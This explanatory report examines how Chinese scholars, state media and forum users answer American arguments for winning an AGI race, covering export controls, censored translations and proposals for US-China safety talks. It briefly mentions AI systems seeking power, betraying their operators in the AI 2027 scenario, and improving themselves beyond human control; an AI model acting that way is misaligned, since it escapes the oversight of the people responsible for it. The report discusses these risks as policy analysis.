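# How Chinese scholars and commentators answer US claims to lead the world in AGI

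## Which American claims are being answered, and who is answering them?

Since 2024, several widely read American writers and some of the largest American AI companies have argued that the United States and its democratic allies must build artificial general intelligence before China does, and then keep China behind. Chinese scholars, think tanks, state newspapers and internet users have replied, mostly by attacking the idea that AI is a race, the American limits on chip sales to China, and the idea that democracies should hold a protected lead.

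Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though definitions vary. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark uses a strict definition, which he credits to the AI researcher Shane Legg, that requires AI to match people at essentially every cognitive task. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, note that the usual American definition comes with the strategic claim that whoever builds AGI first gains a crucial advantage. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the phrase "powerful AI". He repeats his definition of it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or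 weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technology to China. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three aims for the October 2022 rules: to deny China advanced AI chips, to stop it from buying or making substitutes, and to limit the damage to American firms by letting them keep selling weaker chips there. In January 2025 the US extended the rules to advanced AI models. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) reports that US officials reasoned that a model sent anywhere abroad, even to an ally, was more likely to reach China.

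### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his long essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its case for an American lead starts from military power. He argues that once AI systems can do scientific work, their owner will command billions of automated scientists and engineers, and a century of military progress might fit into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in guided munitions, sensors and stealth, and won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give an equally large military advantage. It might even defeat nuclear deterrence, since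 better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones could disable them.

The Gulf War comparison supports Aschenbrenner's argument less than he claims. The coalition's advantage came from equipment that was already built and that crews already knew how to use, but he needs a research lead to produce weapons in the field within a few years. He predicts that robot factories will make this possible, and he concedes that nobody knows how much friction would slow the process.

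He then argues that China can compete. In mid-2024 he rated Chinese models as comparable, at best, to those of second-tier American labs. But Chinese firms could already make chips at 7 nanometres, the generation of Nvidia's A100, and he put Huawei's Ascend 910B at only two to three times worse than an equivalent Nvidia chip in performance per dollar. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit, and in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. The best algorithms were American, but he thought security at the labs so poor that China could simply steal them. (He also praises the chip controls as "incredibly prescient", which sits awkwardly with his view that they will not keep China out.)

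Aschenbrenner predicts all of this only "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI. He presents no evidence that Beijing has begun an all-out effort, and recommends that Americans plan as though it will.

He argues that a Chinese win would be so bad because a ruler with superintelligence could watch everyone and command a perfectly obedient robot army and police, and so prevent the kind of coups and revolts that have ended past dictatorships. He cites the Party's record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong as a reason not to trust its restraint.

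He also values a lead for safety, because a developer two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, can stop for six months to check that it can control its system. He expects no treaty to hold, because if a few months' lead decides everything, each side gains too much by cheating. He therefore wants the democracies to make it plain that they will win, and then offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology, and in return the democracies would stay out of its affairs and give it a share of the peaceful benefits.

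Aschenbrenner therefore argues that the US government has to take charge. He wants the labs to shut out spies, build their computing clusters on American soil, and work with the intelligence agencies and the military. In the next chapter, "The Project", he predicts some form of government AGI programme by 2027 or 2028.

### Amodei's entente

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mainly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and growth. It also has a short passage on geopolitics, the core of which Tegmark quotes. In it, Amodei proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, and use it to set terms for everyone else. Its members would secure their own supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and semiconductor equipment.

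The coalition would then use AI to gain military superiority (Amodei's "stick") and offer AI's benefits (his "carrot") to a growing number of countries, on condition that they support its strategy to promote democracy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the "worst adversaries" would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and the democracies had no rival.

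The two proposals share a structure but would treat China's rulers differently. Aschenbrenner would promise to leave them alone, which a reader in Beijing could take as an offer of coexistence on American terms. Amodei expects uncensored information to weaken them. In extracts annotated by the commentator Richard D. North (2025), Amodei imagines democracies providing AI services and news channels that autocracies "lack the technical ability to block or monitor". His proposal is much harder to read as anything other than a plan to change the regime.

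Both plans have Western critics too. Tegmark argues that an entente would almost guarantee a Chinese effort in response, and that both sides would lose because companies are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. North doubts the mechanism would work because authoritarian governments already control the airwaves and the phones. Amodei still supports the idea. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a version of it to the G7 in June 2026, and Anthropic maintains that elected governments should write AI's rules.

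### From essays to policy

The framing of AI as a race that either the US or China wins is older than these essays. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history, traces it to 2017, when China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. A US commission under Eric Schmidt urged more military AI spending and tighter chip controls in 2021, and the Biden administration imposed broad controls in October 2022. Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI", although several of his officials doubt that AGI is near and measure victory by how much of the world uses American technology.

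A Chinese author who answers "the American claim" may therefore mean the claim that the first country to reach AGI wins everything or the claim that American technology should be the world's standard. An argument against one may not apply to the other.

### The Chinese speakers

Individual scholars sign the fullest replies. Xue Lan heads the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the advisory body that published ethical norms in 2021 calling for AI to stay under human control. Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) under Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Cai Cuihong is deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) at Fudan University in Shanghai. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese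 Academy of Sciences, a state research body, and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction.

These people have access to policymakers, but they work under political constraints. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe academics as a main conduit for policy ideas in China. They add that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national objectives. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes the point more strongly, saying that the Party's political goals create "serious constraints" on companies and scientists.

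The constraints vary by topic, and Chinese experts disagree in public about the dangers of AI itself. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". According to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, a major state-affiliated think tank later ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely to happen soon.

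Scholars in China have less freedom to discuss the Party's own conduct, on which part of the American case rests. A professor in Beijing can call the race story false without political risk, since the government dislikes it too, but could not safely write that Aschenbrenner is right about dictatorship or that China ought to accept a democratic lead. When a Chinese scholar doesn't address that half of the argument, the silence is very weak evidence of what he or she thinks about it. Where a scholar's view matches Beijing's, readers have to judge it by its reasons, because the scholar's endorsement adds little.

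State media have even less room to disagree. *Global Times* is a tabloid under the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, and *Science and Technology Daily* is the science ministry's paper. Neither will depart from the official line on the United States, so their commentary is good evidence of what Beijing wants readers to hear, but not of what Chinese experts believe. The day after the two governments held their first AI talks in Geneva, Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) carried a subheading, attributed to "experts", that praised China's openness and blamed "US hegemony" for undermining joint efforts. When such reports quote scholars, they use a sentence or two that an editor picked rather than an argument published under the scholar's own name.

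Commercial technology sites, such as 36Kr and Huxiu, and forums, such as the question-and-answer site Zhihu, are looser in tone. Their writers can admire American labs and doubt Chinese ones. Many forum users are anonymous. All of them still publish inside what Singer and colleagues call a "strictly managed information environment", where platforms delete what the authorities forbid. A popular answer may therefore reflect widespread opinion or only what moderators did not delete.

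### How the replies reach English readers

Few people outside China read any of this in the original. Concordia AI is probably the richest source on the safety side. It published its first *State of AI Safety in China* report, about 160 pages long, in October 2023. According to the summary in *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), the report was meant to close a gap that Concordia's staff saw in foreign understanding. The latest edition came out in July 2026, and AI Safety in China published its 31st regular brief on 29 October, with an analysis of China's own new AI export controls. Concordia also takes part in the discussion, and Xue Lan was among the speakers at the safety forum it held in Shanghai in 2026.

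That position gives the newsletter knowledge but also affects which texts it picks. After Trump's visit to China in May 2026, it ran *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad summarised commentaries by Xiao, her CISS colleague Sun Chenghao, and Cai, along with an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign researchers link to the Ministry of State Security. Wagner and Lindblad cautioned that such views help shape the domestic debate but are not official policy. All four pieces favoured cooperation. Four texts chosen by a safety consultancy in the week of a summit cannot establish that Chinese experts generally lean that way, though they may well do so.

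Other channels select material differently. Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI translates Chinese articles and reports, and its readers vote on what comes next, as they did for *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Voting favours topics that already interest English-speaking readers. Zichen Wang, a former reporter for the state news agency Xinhua, founded Pekingnology, which translates a broader range of Chinese policy writing. Schneider, who appears in *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, hosts ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter that combines interviews and translations with its own analysis.

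How hopeful experts are about US-China talks on AI seems to depend on which experts are asked. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (2026) surveyed specialists in US-China relations and veterans of Track II dialogues (unofficial talks between experts from two countries) on which topics the two governments could usefully discuss. The relations specialists gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful on nearly every issue. Xiao and Fu belong to the Track II world, as do many of the Westerners who quote them.

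Some scholars publish directly in English. Fu Ying has written for the *South China Morning Post*, Tsinghua CISS publishes English articles arguing that foreigners overlook China's openness to talks on AI safety, and CGAIG issued Yao Xu and colleagues' *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026) in English. These texts contain no translators' errors, but they are written for foreigners, and an author may put things differently for Chinese readers.

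Translation also causes confusion. Transformer points out that the Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who promotes it may mean a tool for many industries rather than a machine that outdoes people. The word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security". China's 2023 rules on generative AI require *anquan* assessments, which Singer and colleagues found were mainly about preventing politically sensitive output. An English reader who sees them called "AI safety" rules could mistake censorship for a precaution against losing control of AI. Caixin Global now offers AI translations of its Chinese magazine but warns that they may contain inaccuracies. Terminology is difficult even in face-to-face talks. Xiao and Zhu recall in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the Track II project begun by Fu Ying and the retired US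 general John Allen needed a working group on terminology. The group settled 25 terms, but the two sides still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence.

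## How were Aschenbrenner's essay and similar texts received in China?

American arguments about AGI also reach Chinese readers through translators and editors, often without their references to China. Technology sites and WeChat accounts summarised Aschenbrenner's essay and three similar texts, mostly without taking sides. Forum users argued with at least one of these texts, but no Chinese scholar seems to have published a signed reply to Aschenbrenner.

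### What 61 Chinese items reported

The best evidence comes from Calvin Duff's *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), which AI Frontiers published in May. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, collected 61 items from mainland Chinese media during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They discuss four Western texts: Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), and *AI 2027*. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence in which any state that tries to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. *AI 2027* is a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, in which two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, race to superintelligence.

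| Text | Published | Chinese items | Likely total readership | Items mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | 13 | hundreds of thousands | no separate figure |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | March 2025 | 6 | hundreds of thousands | no separate figure |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | over 20 | over 1 million | 60% |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | January 2026 | over 20 | over 1 million | 18% |

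Aschenbrenner's essay is the oldest of the four texts, but it drew fewer items than the two most recent texts. Some of the 13 items on it appeared about a year after its publication, when his hedge fund's returns made news. State-affiliated bodies paid little attention to any of the four. The Paper, a state media outlet, ran pieces on *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. Duff found no other items from state-affiliated bodies.

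Of the 61 items, 85% took no position on the text they described, and about nine did. Duff calls the general pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement", and some of the coverage was warm. AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", although he is among the best-known supporters of chip controls against China. But a neutral summary isn't good evidence of sympathy, because a writer who disagrees with a text or has no opinion of it can produce one just as easily.

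Only 43% of the items mentioned competition between the US and China at all, and nearly all of those did so in passing. Duff gives no separate rate for Aschenbrenner's essay or *Superintelligence Strategy*, but his other figures allow a rough estimate. The two published rates fit 12 of 20 items on *AI 2027* and 4 of 22 on Amodei's essay. Since 43% of 61 is about 26, that leaves about ten of the other 19 items, or roughly half. (Duff writes "over 20" for both of the larger groups, so the true number could be slightly different.)

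It isn't clear how many of those ten items were about each text. A summary of *Superintelligence Strategy* could hardly avoid mentioning the rivalry, because the text is largely about deterrence between the United States and China. If all six items on it mentioned the competition, only about four of the 13 on Aschenbrenner's essay did, and the other nine described his forecasts without mentioning the competition he wanted the United States to win.

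These numbers are less exact than they look. Duff's article does not include his search terms, his rules for classifying items or a list of the items, so nobody else can repeat the count. He also doesn't explain in it how he treated republished articles, which are common on Chinese sites. If one editor removes mentions of China from an article and two other sites run the same version, the omission might be counted three times.

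### How writers removed China

Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial news site, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, but Duff found that it left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The translation kept Amodei's general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI, so readers could learn that he fears AI-enabled dictatorship but not which government he has most in mind. In another translation, a Chinese headhunting firm replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

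*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an earlier study posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, describes individual items in more detail. It covers nine Chinese items, mostly from the first few days after the scenario came out: one news article, one forum thread, two videos and five blog posts. Going by the post's descriptions, five of the nine mentioned the US-China race. That is close to Duff's 60% for the same text, although the two samples may overlap.

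AI Era's news article on *AI 2027* appeared on WeChat, then on Sina Finance and then in The Paper. Its timeline listed eight events from the scenario, none of which involved China. It skipped from early 2026 to late 2026, although *AI 2027* has China waking up to AGI in the middle of that year. One blogger on Tencent News left out the US-China rivalry but kept that entry, and joked that China had surely woken up ahead of schedule. AI Era's article also gave the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71. Several other items repeated the mistake, so their writers were probably copying from one another.

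Among the nine, writers who kept China in the story tended to be obscure or careful. A post on Juejin, a site for programmers, covered the race, the theft of American models and even Taiwan. It presented the scenario as "a science fiction article" and had 24 views two weeks later. The blogger Liu Wei covered most of the same material but called China 东大, roughly "East Big". Liu used a blogging service that is hard to run from the mainland, and may live abroad.

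### The argument on Zhihu

The most popular discussion in the earlier study was a Zhihu thread where users gave their opinions of *AI 2027*. It had at least 36 answers and about 155,000 views within two weeks. Users in this thread did discuss China, and many objected to how the scenario portrayed it.

According to *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage*, a user called Hu Yiming placed the scenario within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" among people around OpenAI. Hu accepted that AI might advance quickly, but questioned the scenario's assumptions about how hard it will be to make AI systems follow human intentions, warned against developing AGI behind closed doors, and criticised the anti-China framing, above all on semiconductor controls. Other users in the thread cited Aschenbrenner, whose plan for a government programme Duff likens to the Manhattan Project.

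Other users questioned the motives behind the forecast. Two dismissed it as "semi-science fiction", and at least one user suggested it was meant to influence US policy. Another complained that it was "full of anti-China sentiments" and asked why former OpenAI staff should hate China when, by the user's figure, Chinese immigrants made up 28% of OpenAI. Some wanted Beijing to take Taiwan or be tougher on the United States. But one user took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well.

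Hu's objection is the most substantial of these, because it would still apply if the forecast were honest and its timing right. The complaint about motives doesn't bear on whether the forecast is correct. The thread cannot represent Chinese opinion in general, because its contributors chose to answer and moderators had much less reason to delete criticism of American chip controls than a defence of them.

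### Why the summaries leave China out

Both studies suggest reasons for the omissions. Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of these cuts themselves, partly because their audience cares more about new technology than about geopolitics. This could explain many short summaries of Amodei's essay, which covers several kinds of risk. A writer with limited space might drop the one about China. *AI 2027* is harder to retell without the race, which drives its plot, and this may be why more summaries of it mention the competition.

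Readers' interests cannot explain the Wall Street News translation, though. It includes almost all of a very long essay, so the editor wasn't short of space, and the omitted paragraph on the Party was unlikely to bore readers more than the rest. The headhunting firm's phrase "large state entities" didn't save space either. Political caution is a much better explanation for both cases.

The American texts' material about the Party is riskier to discuss in China than the AI rivalry itself. In a September Global Times report, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) quoted Chinese experts who openly attacked the American habit of treating AI as a race. *AI 2027*, by contrast, has scenes of a coup against the Party and of Chinese AI systems betraying it, and Amodei warns of an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". State media can repeat some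 American accusations in order to rebut them, but a technology account that summarises a text neutrally would have to repeat them without a rebuttal, so leaving the whole subject out may seem safer.

Duff thinks state instruction is unlikely, because the original texts are freely available in China and some Chinese items name China. The first reason is fairly weak. As *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage* points out, censors concentrate on material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and a long report in English probably can't. Censors might leave the original alone and still give guidance to Chinese editors. The second reason is better, since a general order would probably have removed the Juejin post and much of the Zhihu thread, but it doesn't rule out guidance given only to large news sites.

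Self-censorship seems the most likely explanation for the cuts that concern the Party. AI Era probably made the cut in its article itself, before the state outlet republished it. But a published article doesn't show whether its author was nervous, an editor had a house rule or an official telephoned. Finding out would require interviewing the people involved or obtaining their drafts and instructions, which neither study did.

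Both studies also miss anything that censors deleted before the researchers looked, and neither compares the Chinese items with summaries from other countries. A reader of the LessWrong post suggested doing the same analysis for Western coverage of *AI 2027*. That would help because some American and European summaries presumably leave out the rivalry too, and only the difference between the Chinese and Western rates would need an explanation specific to China.

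The LessWrong post proposes watching censorship for signs that Beijing has, in the American phrase, "woken up" to AGI. If China's leaders came to see AGI as a matter of national security, they might block foreign forecasts, tighten control of the discussion at home and issue an official line. Duff reports no such pattern a year later, and concludes that there was "no coherent, state-led narrative around transformative AI" in China as of May 2026. This is only weak evidence against the kind of all-out Chinese effort Aschenbrenner expects, because a government could pursue AGI in earnest without blocking an English essay, especially if it thought the essay was useful for its engineers to read.

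### Replies that name their target

Chinese-language searches for Aschenbrenner's name (阿申布伦纳) and the usual translation of his essay's title (态势感知) mostly return financial news. His hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, lost about 67% in July 2026 and had to sell most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel. Chinese newspapers now call him the "AI stock god" (AI股神), with varying degrees of irony.

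These articles usually present the 2024 essay as the first step in Aschenbrenner's financial career. Li Dan, in *AI“神童”折戟华尔街* ("AI 'prodigy' comes to grief on Wall Street"), reported for Wall Street News that the essay had predicted AGI within years and a global AI race. *对冲基金Situational Awareness资产规模降至100亿美元*, a brief report by the technology site TMTPost, describes the essay as a warning about the risks of an AI race. This is accurate but incomplete, and a reader could easily take Aschenbrenner for an opponent of the race. Huxiu's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026) covered the 167-page letter he sent investors in November, reporting his forecast that superintelligence might arrive in 2028 and his bets on memory chips, electricity and Anthropic.

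None of them is a signed scholarly reply to *Situational Awareness*, though one may well exist. Many Chinese journal articles are in the subscription database CNKI, and a lot of expert commentary appears only on WeChat. Ordinary search engines cover both badly. The state-backed think tank's discussion of *Superintelligence Strategy* is just as hard to find, and Duff neither names the institution nor describes its view. That discussion is the only known response from a body close to the Chinese government to a proposal that involves sabotaging rivals' AI projects.

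The closest thing to an answer is an essay on American and Chinese paths to AGI by Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai. It appeared in June 2026 in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua's CISS by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). Lu names none of the four texts. For the American position, Lu relies on executive orders and other government documents, from the Obama administration's 2016 report on AI to Trump's 2025 action plan. As a scholar who advises on policy, Lu may care more about US government actions than about a former OpenAI employee's recommendations.

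Chinese critics sometimes answer Americans by name. In August 2026 Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the Global Times, responded to a *Foreign Affairs* article by Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defence, who had warned that China was close to an AI model capable of serious cyberattacks. As Suo Yanqi (2026) reported in *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* ("Former US defence official hypes 'China AI threat'"), Wang Yiwei of Renmin University compared Sulmeyer to a thief shouting "stop thief", since the US military was already using AI models in its war with Iran. The report repeated Sulmeyer's claims about Taiwan and about the copying of American models, so even these could be printed in a rebuttal. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* includes a Chinese engineer's direct reply to Amodei, criticising his comments on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

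## Why do Chinese scholars reject the race framing, and what do they propose instead?

Chinese scholars who advise on AI policy object mainly to how Washington talks about the technology. They write much less about whether AGI would give its first owner lasting power, which is Aschenbrenner and Amodei's main worry. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS has published the fullest version of the objection.

### Xiao Qian's argument

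In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao argues that the race framing has three faults. It hides how much the US and Chinese AI industries depend on each other, since supply chains, researchers and open-source software all cross borders. It rewards speed, so each side shares less information, delays cooperation on safety and is more likely to overlook new dangers. It also deepens mistrust, because officials who see every gain by the other side as their own loss will interpret even a precaution as hostile.

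Xiao spends most of the essay on mistrust. She worries that if one government's AI system malfunctions, the other might mistake this for a coordinated attack, or see a political signal in an unintended output. Officials need time to find out who caused an incident, and fast AI systems give them less.

In the June 2026 CISS collection by Xiao and colleagues, her colleague Dong Ting applies similar reasoning to fake videos. A convincing fake takes minutes to make, but forensic experts need days or weeks to check one, and few leaders can tell an angry public to wait. Dong notes that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Americans took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy. The US and Soviet governments set up their hotline the following year.

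Interdependence is the weakest of Xiao's points against someone like Aschenbrenner. Two countries can race while buying from the same suppliers, and one can use the other's dependence against it. On speed, Aschenbrenner agrees with Xiao that a close race is dangerous, which is why he wants a lead long enough to allow a pause. Xiao doesn't discuss whether such a lead would work. Her point about mistrust is harder for him to answer, because a state that is falling behind has more reason to suspect an attack when an AI system fails. But she gives no example of a government making this mistake, so the danger is plausible but still hypothetical.

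Xiao thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and proposes small steps instead. The two countries could compare how they test AI systems for safety, run joint or parallel exercises on system failures, and agree on terminology. They could also look for a way to tell each other about AI incidents, especially when the cause is uncertain. Experts already have some practice at this because CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019.

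Her model is the Cold War, when the superpowers set up hotlines and signed arms control agreements. They did so during an arms race that neither side denied, which suggests rivals can manage shared dangers without changing how they describe the rivalry. This weakens her claim that moving beyond the rhetoric of rivalry is "a necessary step", though the practical proposals don't depend on that claim.

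*Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) goes further than Xiao. Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, wants both governments to set up a joint committee to keep an up-to-date list of warning signs in AI models, such as attempts to gain power. Companies might resist, because rivals could learn what a model can do from a report on its dangerous behaviour. Xiao's exchanges on testing would face the same problem on a smaller scale.

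### Xue Lan and Zeng Yi on Capitol Hill

Two other Chinese critics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, spoke directly to an American audience when Senator Bernie Sanders invited them to a panel on the existential risks of AI with Tegmark and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Xue and Zeng joined by video at seven in the morning on 30 April 2026, Beijing time, when it was still the evening of 29 April in Washington. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) gives the Washington date, while Chinese accounts use 30 April, probably because of the time difference.

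Xue told Sanders that people first had to correct the "inaccurate narrative" of a race between the United States and China. He pointed out that a disruptive invention could put companies from other countries ahead. In *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), the text of his answers published by his institute, I-AIIG, he describes the "ultimate race" as one among global companies to offer better models with less risk to society. Xue therefore keeps the idea of a race but treats companies, rather than the two countries, as the competitors. His argument does little to address the fear that the first company to build AGI will dominate everyone else, since a winner from a third country would be just as powerful.

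He made a stronger argument in a speech at Tsinghua, published in July 2026 and translated in Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026). He criticised technological determinism, the belief that better technology will transform society by itself, and said it underlies forecasts that AGI will arrive within two or three years and bring trillions of dollars in growth. He compared today's AI models to the engines of early cars. Ford cut the price of its cars from $850 to $300, but mass motoring also required better roads, petrol stations, insurance, driving licences and traffic laws. California regulators had told him a few years earlier that self-driving lorries were technically ready for motorways, but that opposition from drivers' unions would keep them off the road.

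If Xue is right, a company gains little from having the best model for six months, because hospitals and haulage companies cannot adopt it in that time. The argument is weaker for uses that don't need anyone's acceptance. An AI company can use its own model for AI research as soon as the model is ready, and Aschenbrenner's forecast relies on such automated research. Xue takes that possibility seriously too, saying in an interview with the *People's Daily*, which Pekingnology (2026) also translated, that AI must never reach the stage of improving itself without human engineers.

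Zeng objects for a different reason. He thinks the goal of the race, superintelligence, is itself dangerous. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he told Sanders that nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe, or a practical method for doing so. He recalled that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement calling for a halt to it. He barely mentioned the US-China rivalry, and which country built superintelligence first would make little difference to his argument.

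Zeng traces much of the danger to people. His institute sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found parallels for them in human society, since models learn from human data. He also doubts that anyone can build a perfectly safe AI, and cites the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Their results rule out a general method for settling every question about every program, but still allow proofs about particular programs, so his conclusion remains uncertain. In the long term, he hopes for a "super altruistic" AI, and he thinks people could help bring it about by treating animals better.

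The three scholars would therefore want different things from the two governments. Xiao wants them to stop misreading each other, and a hotline might help. Zeng would need both to hold back their own companies, which none of Xiao's small steps would achieve. On the panel, Zeng asked for "concrete, implementable" measures but named few besides keeping AI out of decisions on nuclear weapons. Xue has the most confidence in regulators. He told Sanders that China writes rules quickly, corrects them later and works with companies instead of playing "cat and mouse". He admitted that the system still had weaknesses.

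The panel annoyed many Americans. The *Washington Post* called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy in an editorial. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard.

### Lu Chuanying's two paths

Lu Chuanying's essay in the collection by Xiao and colleagues questions whether the two countries are pursuing the same goal. Lu argues that the United States follows a "model-centric path", in which a few large companies concentrate money and computing power on ever better models, with AGI as the ultimate goal, and the country expects to set the world's standards through its lead. Lu's examples include the Stargate data-centre project and the Genesis Mission of November 2025, which brought advanced models into government science programmes.

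Lu says China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which the state coordinates computing networks, data and places to test new uses, and spreads AI through factories and public services. Lu cites the 2017 national AI plan and a January 2026 policy on AI in manufacturing, and says that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. On this view, there is no single moment when one country wins. Lu refuses to rank the two approaches. The American one could commit the country to a technical method that stops working, while the Chinese one takes more to coordinate and makes breakthroughs hard to predict.

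Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* supports much of this description. Chinese developers compete on efficiency, on winning users and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots, and they talk less about AGI than Americans do. But the article also gives a reason that Lu omits, which is that American chip controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match their American rivals' computing power. Four of those rivals had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. China's approach is therefore partly a response to scarcity, and its companies might behave more like American ones if they had the chips.

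Different routes can also lead to the same place, and Lu describes both routes as paths to AGI, a "strategic asset". If a large model can suddenly do most scientific work, the country that concentrated on models will have it first, and widespread use of weaker AI in factories may not make up the difference. If progress is gradual and most of the benefit comes from use, China's approach looks better. Lu stresses how uncertain all this is, which is a good reason to doubt that a race is under way but doesn't rule one out.

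### An equal voice at the United Nations

Xiao's alternative goes beyond talks with Washington. In an August 2026 column for *China Daily*, a state newspaper, she contrasts countries that treat AI as a strategic asset with those that treat it as a public good for the whole world, and places China in the second group (reproduced in CISS's *Beyond the AI race*, 2026). She credits China with defending the central role of the United Nations, so that developed and developing countries have "an equal voice" in the rules. In July, China had launched the World AI Cooperation Organization and promised 5,000 training places for developing countries.

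Xue told the *People's Daily* that the UN's decisions carry legitimacy because it has 193 member states, and that a country that ignores them faces moral condemnation. He expected the new organisation to turn UN principles into action, and denied that China wanted it to replace the UN. By then 29 countries, most of them from the Global South, had responded to China's initiative.

Yet the same scholars want China and the United States to deal with the most serious risks between themselves. Xiao writes in her column that the two leading AI powers share a responsibility to discuss safety standards and crisis communication. Sun Chenghao, another CISS scholar, suggests building on Xi Jinping and Joe Biden's November 2024 agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Sun proposes that the two countries next persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, and also take it to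 the UN.

Sun says the arrangement reflects the responsibilities that come with the capabilities of China and the United States, and insists it is not a "G2", in which the two would run world affairs together. But Sun also writes that no effective framework can function without both countries. Even if their role is called a responsibility, most other governments would then be voting on a text that Beijing and Washington had already settled.

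The two ideas could fit together if they covered different subjects. Only countries that build the most advanced models can warn each other about them, while access to AI and training concern every country. Xiao does not make this distinction and asks for an equal voice in AI governance rules in general. The proposal also suits Beijing, since many developing countries want affordable AI and Chinese companies give much of theirs away.

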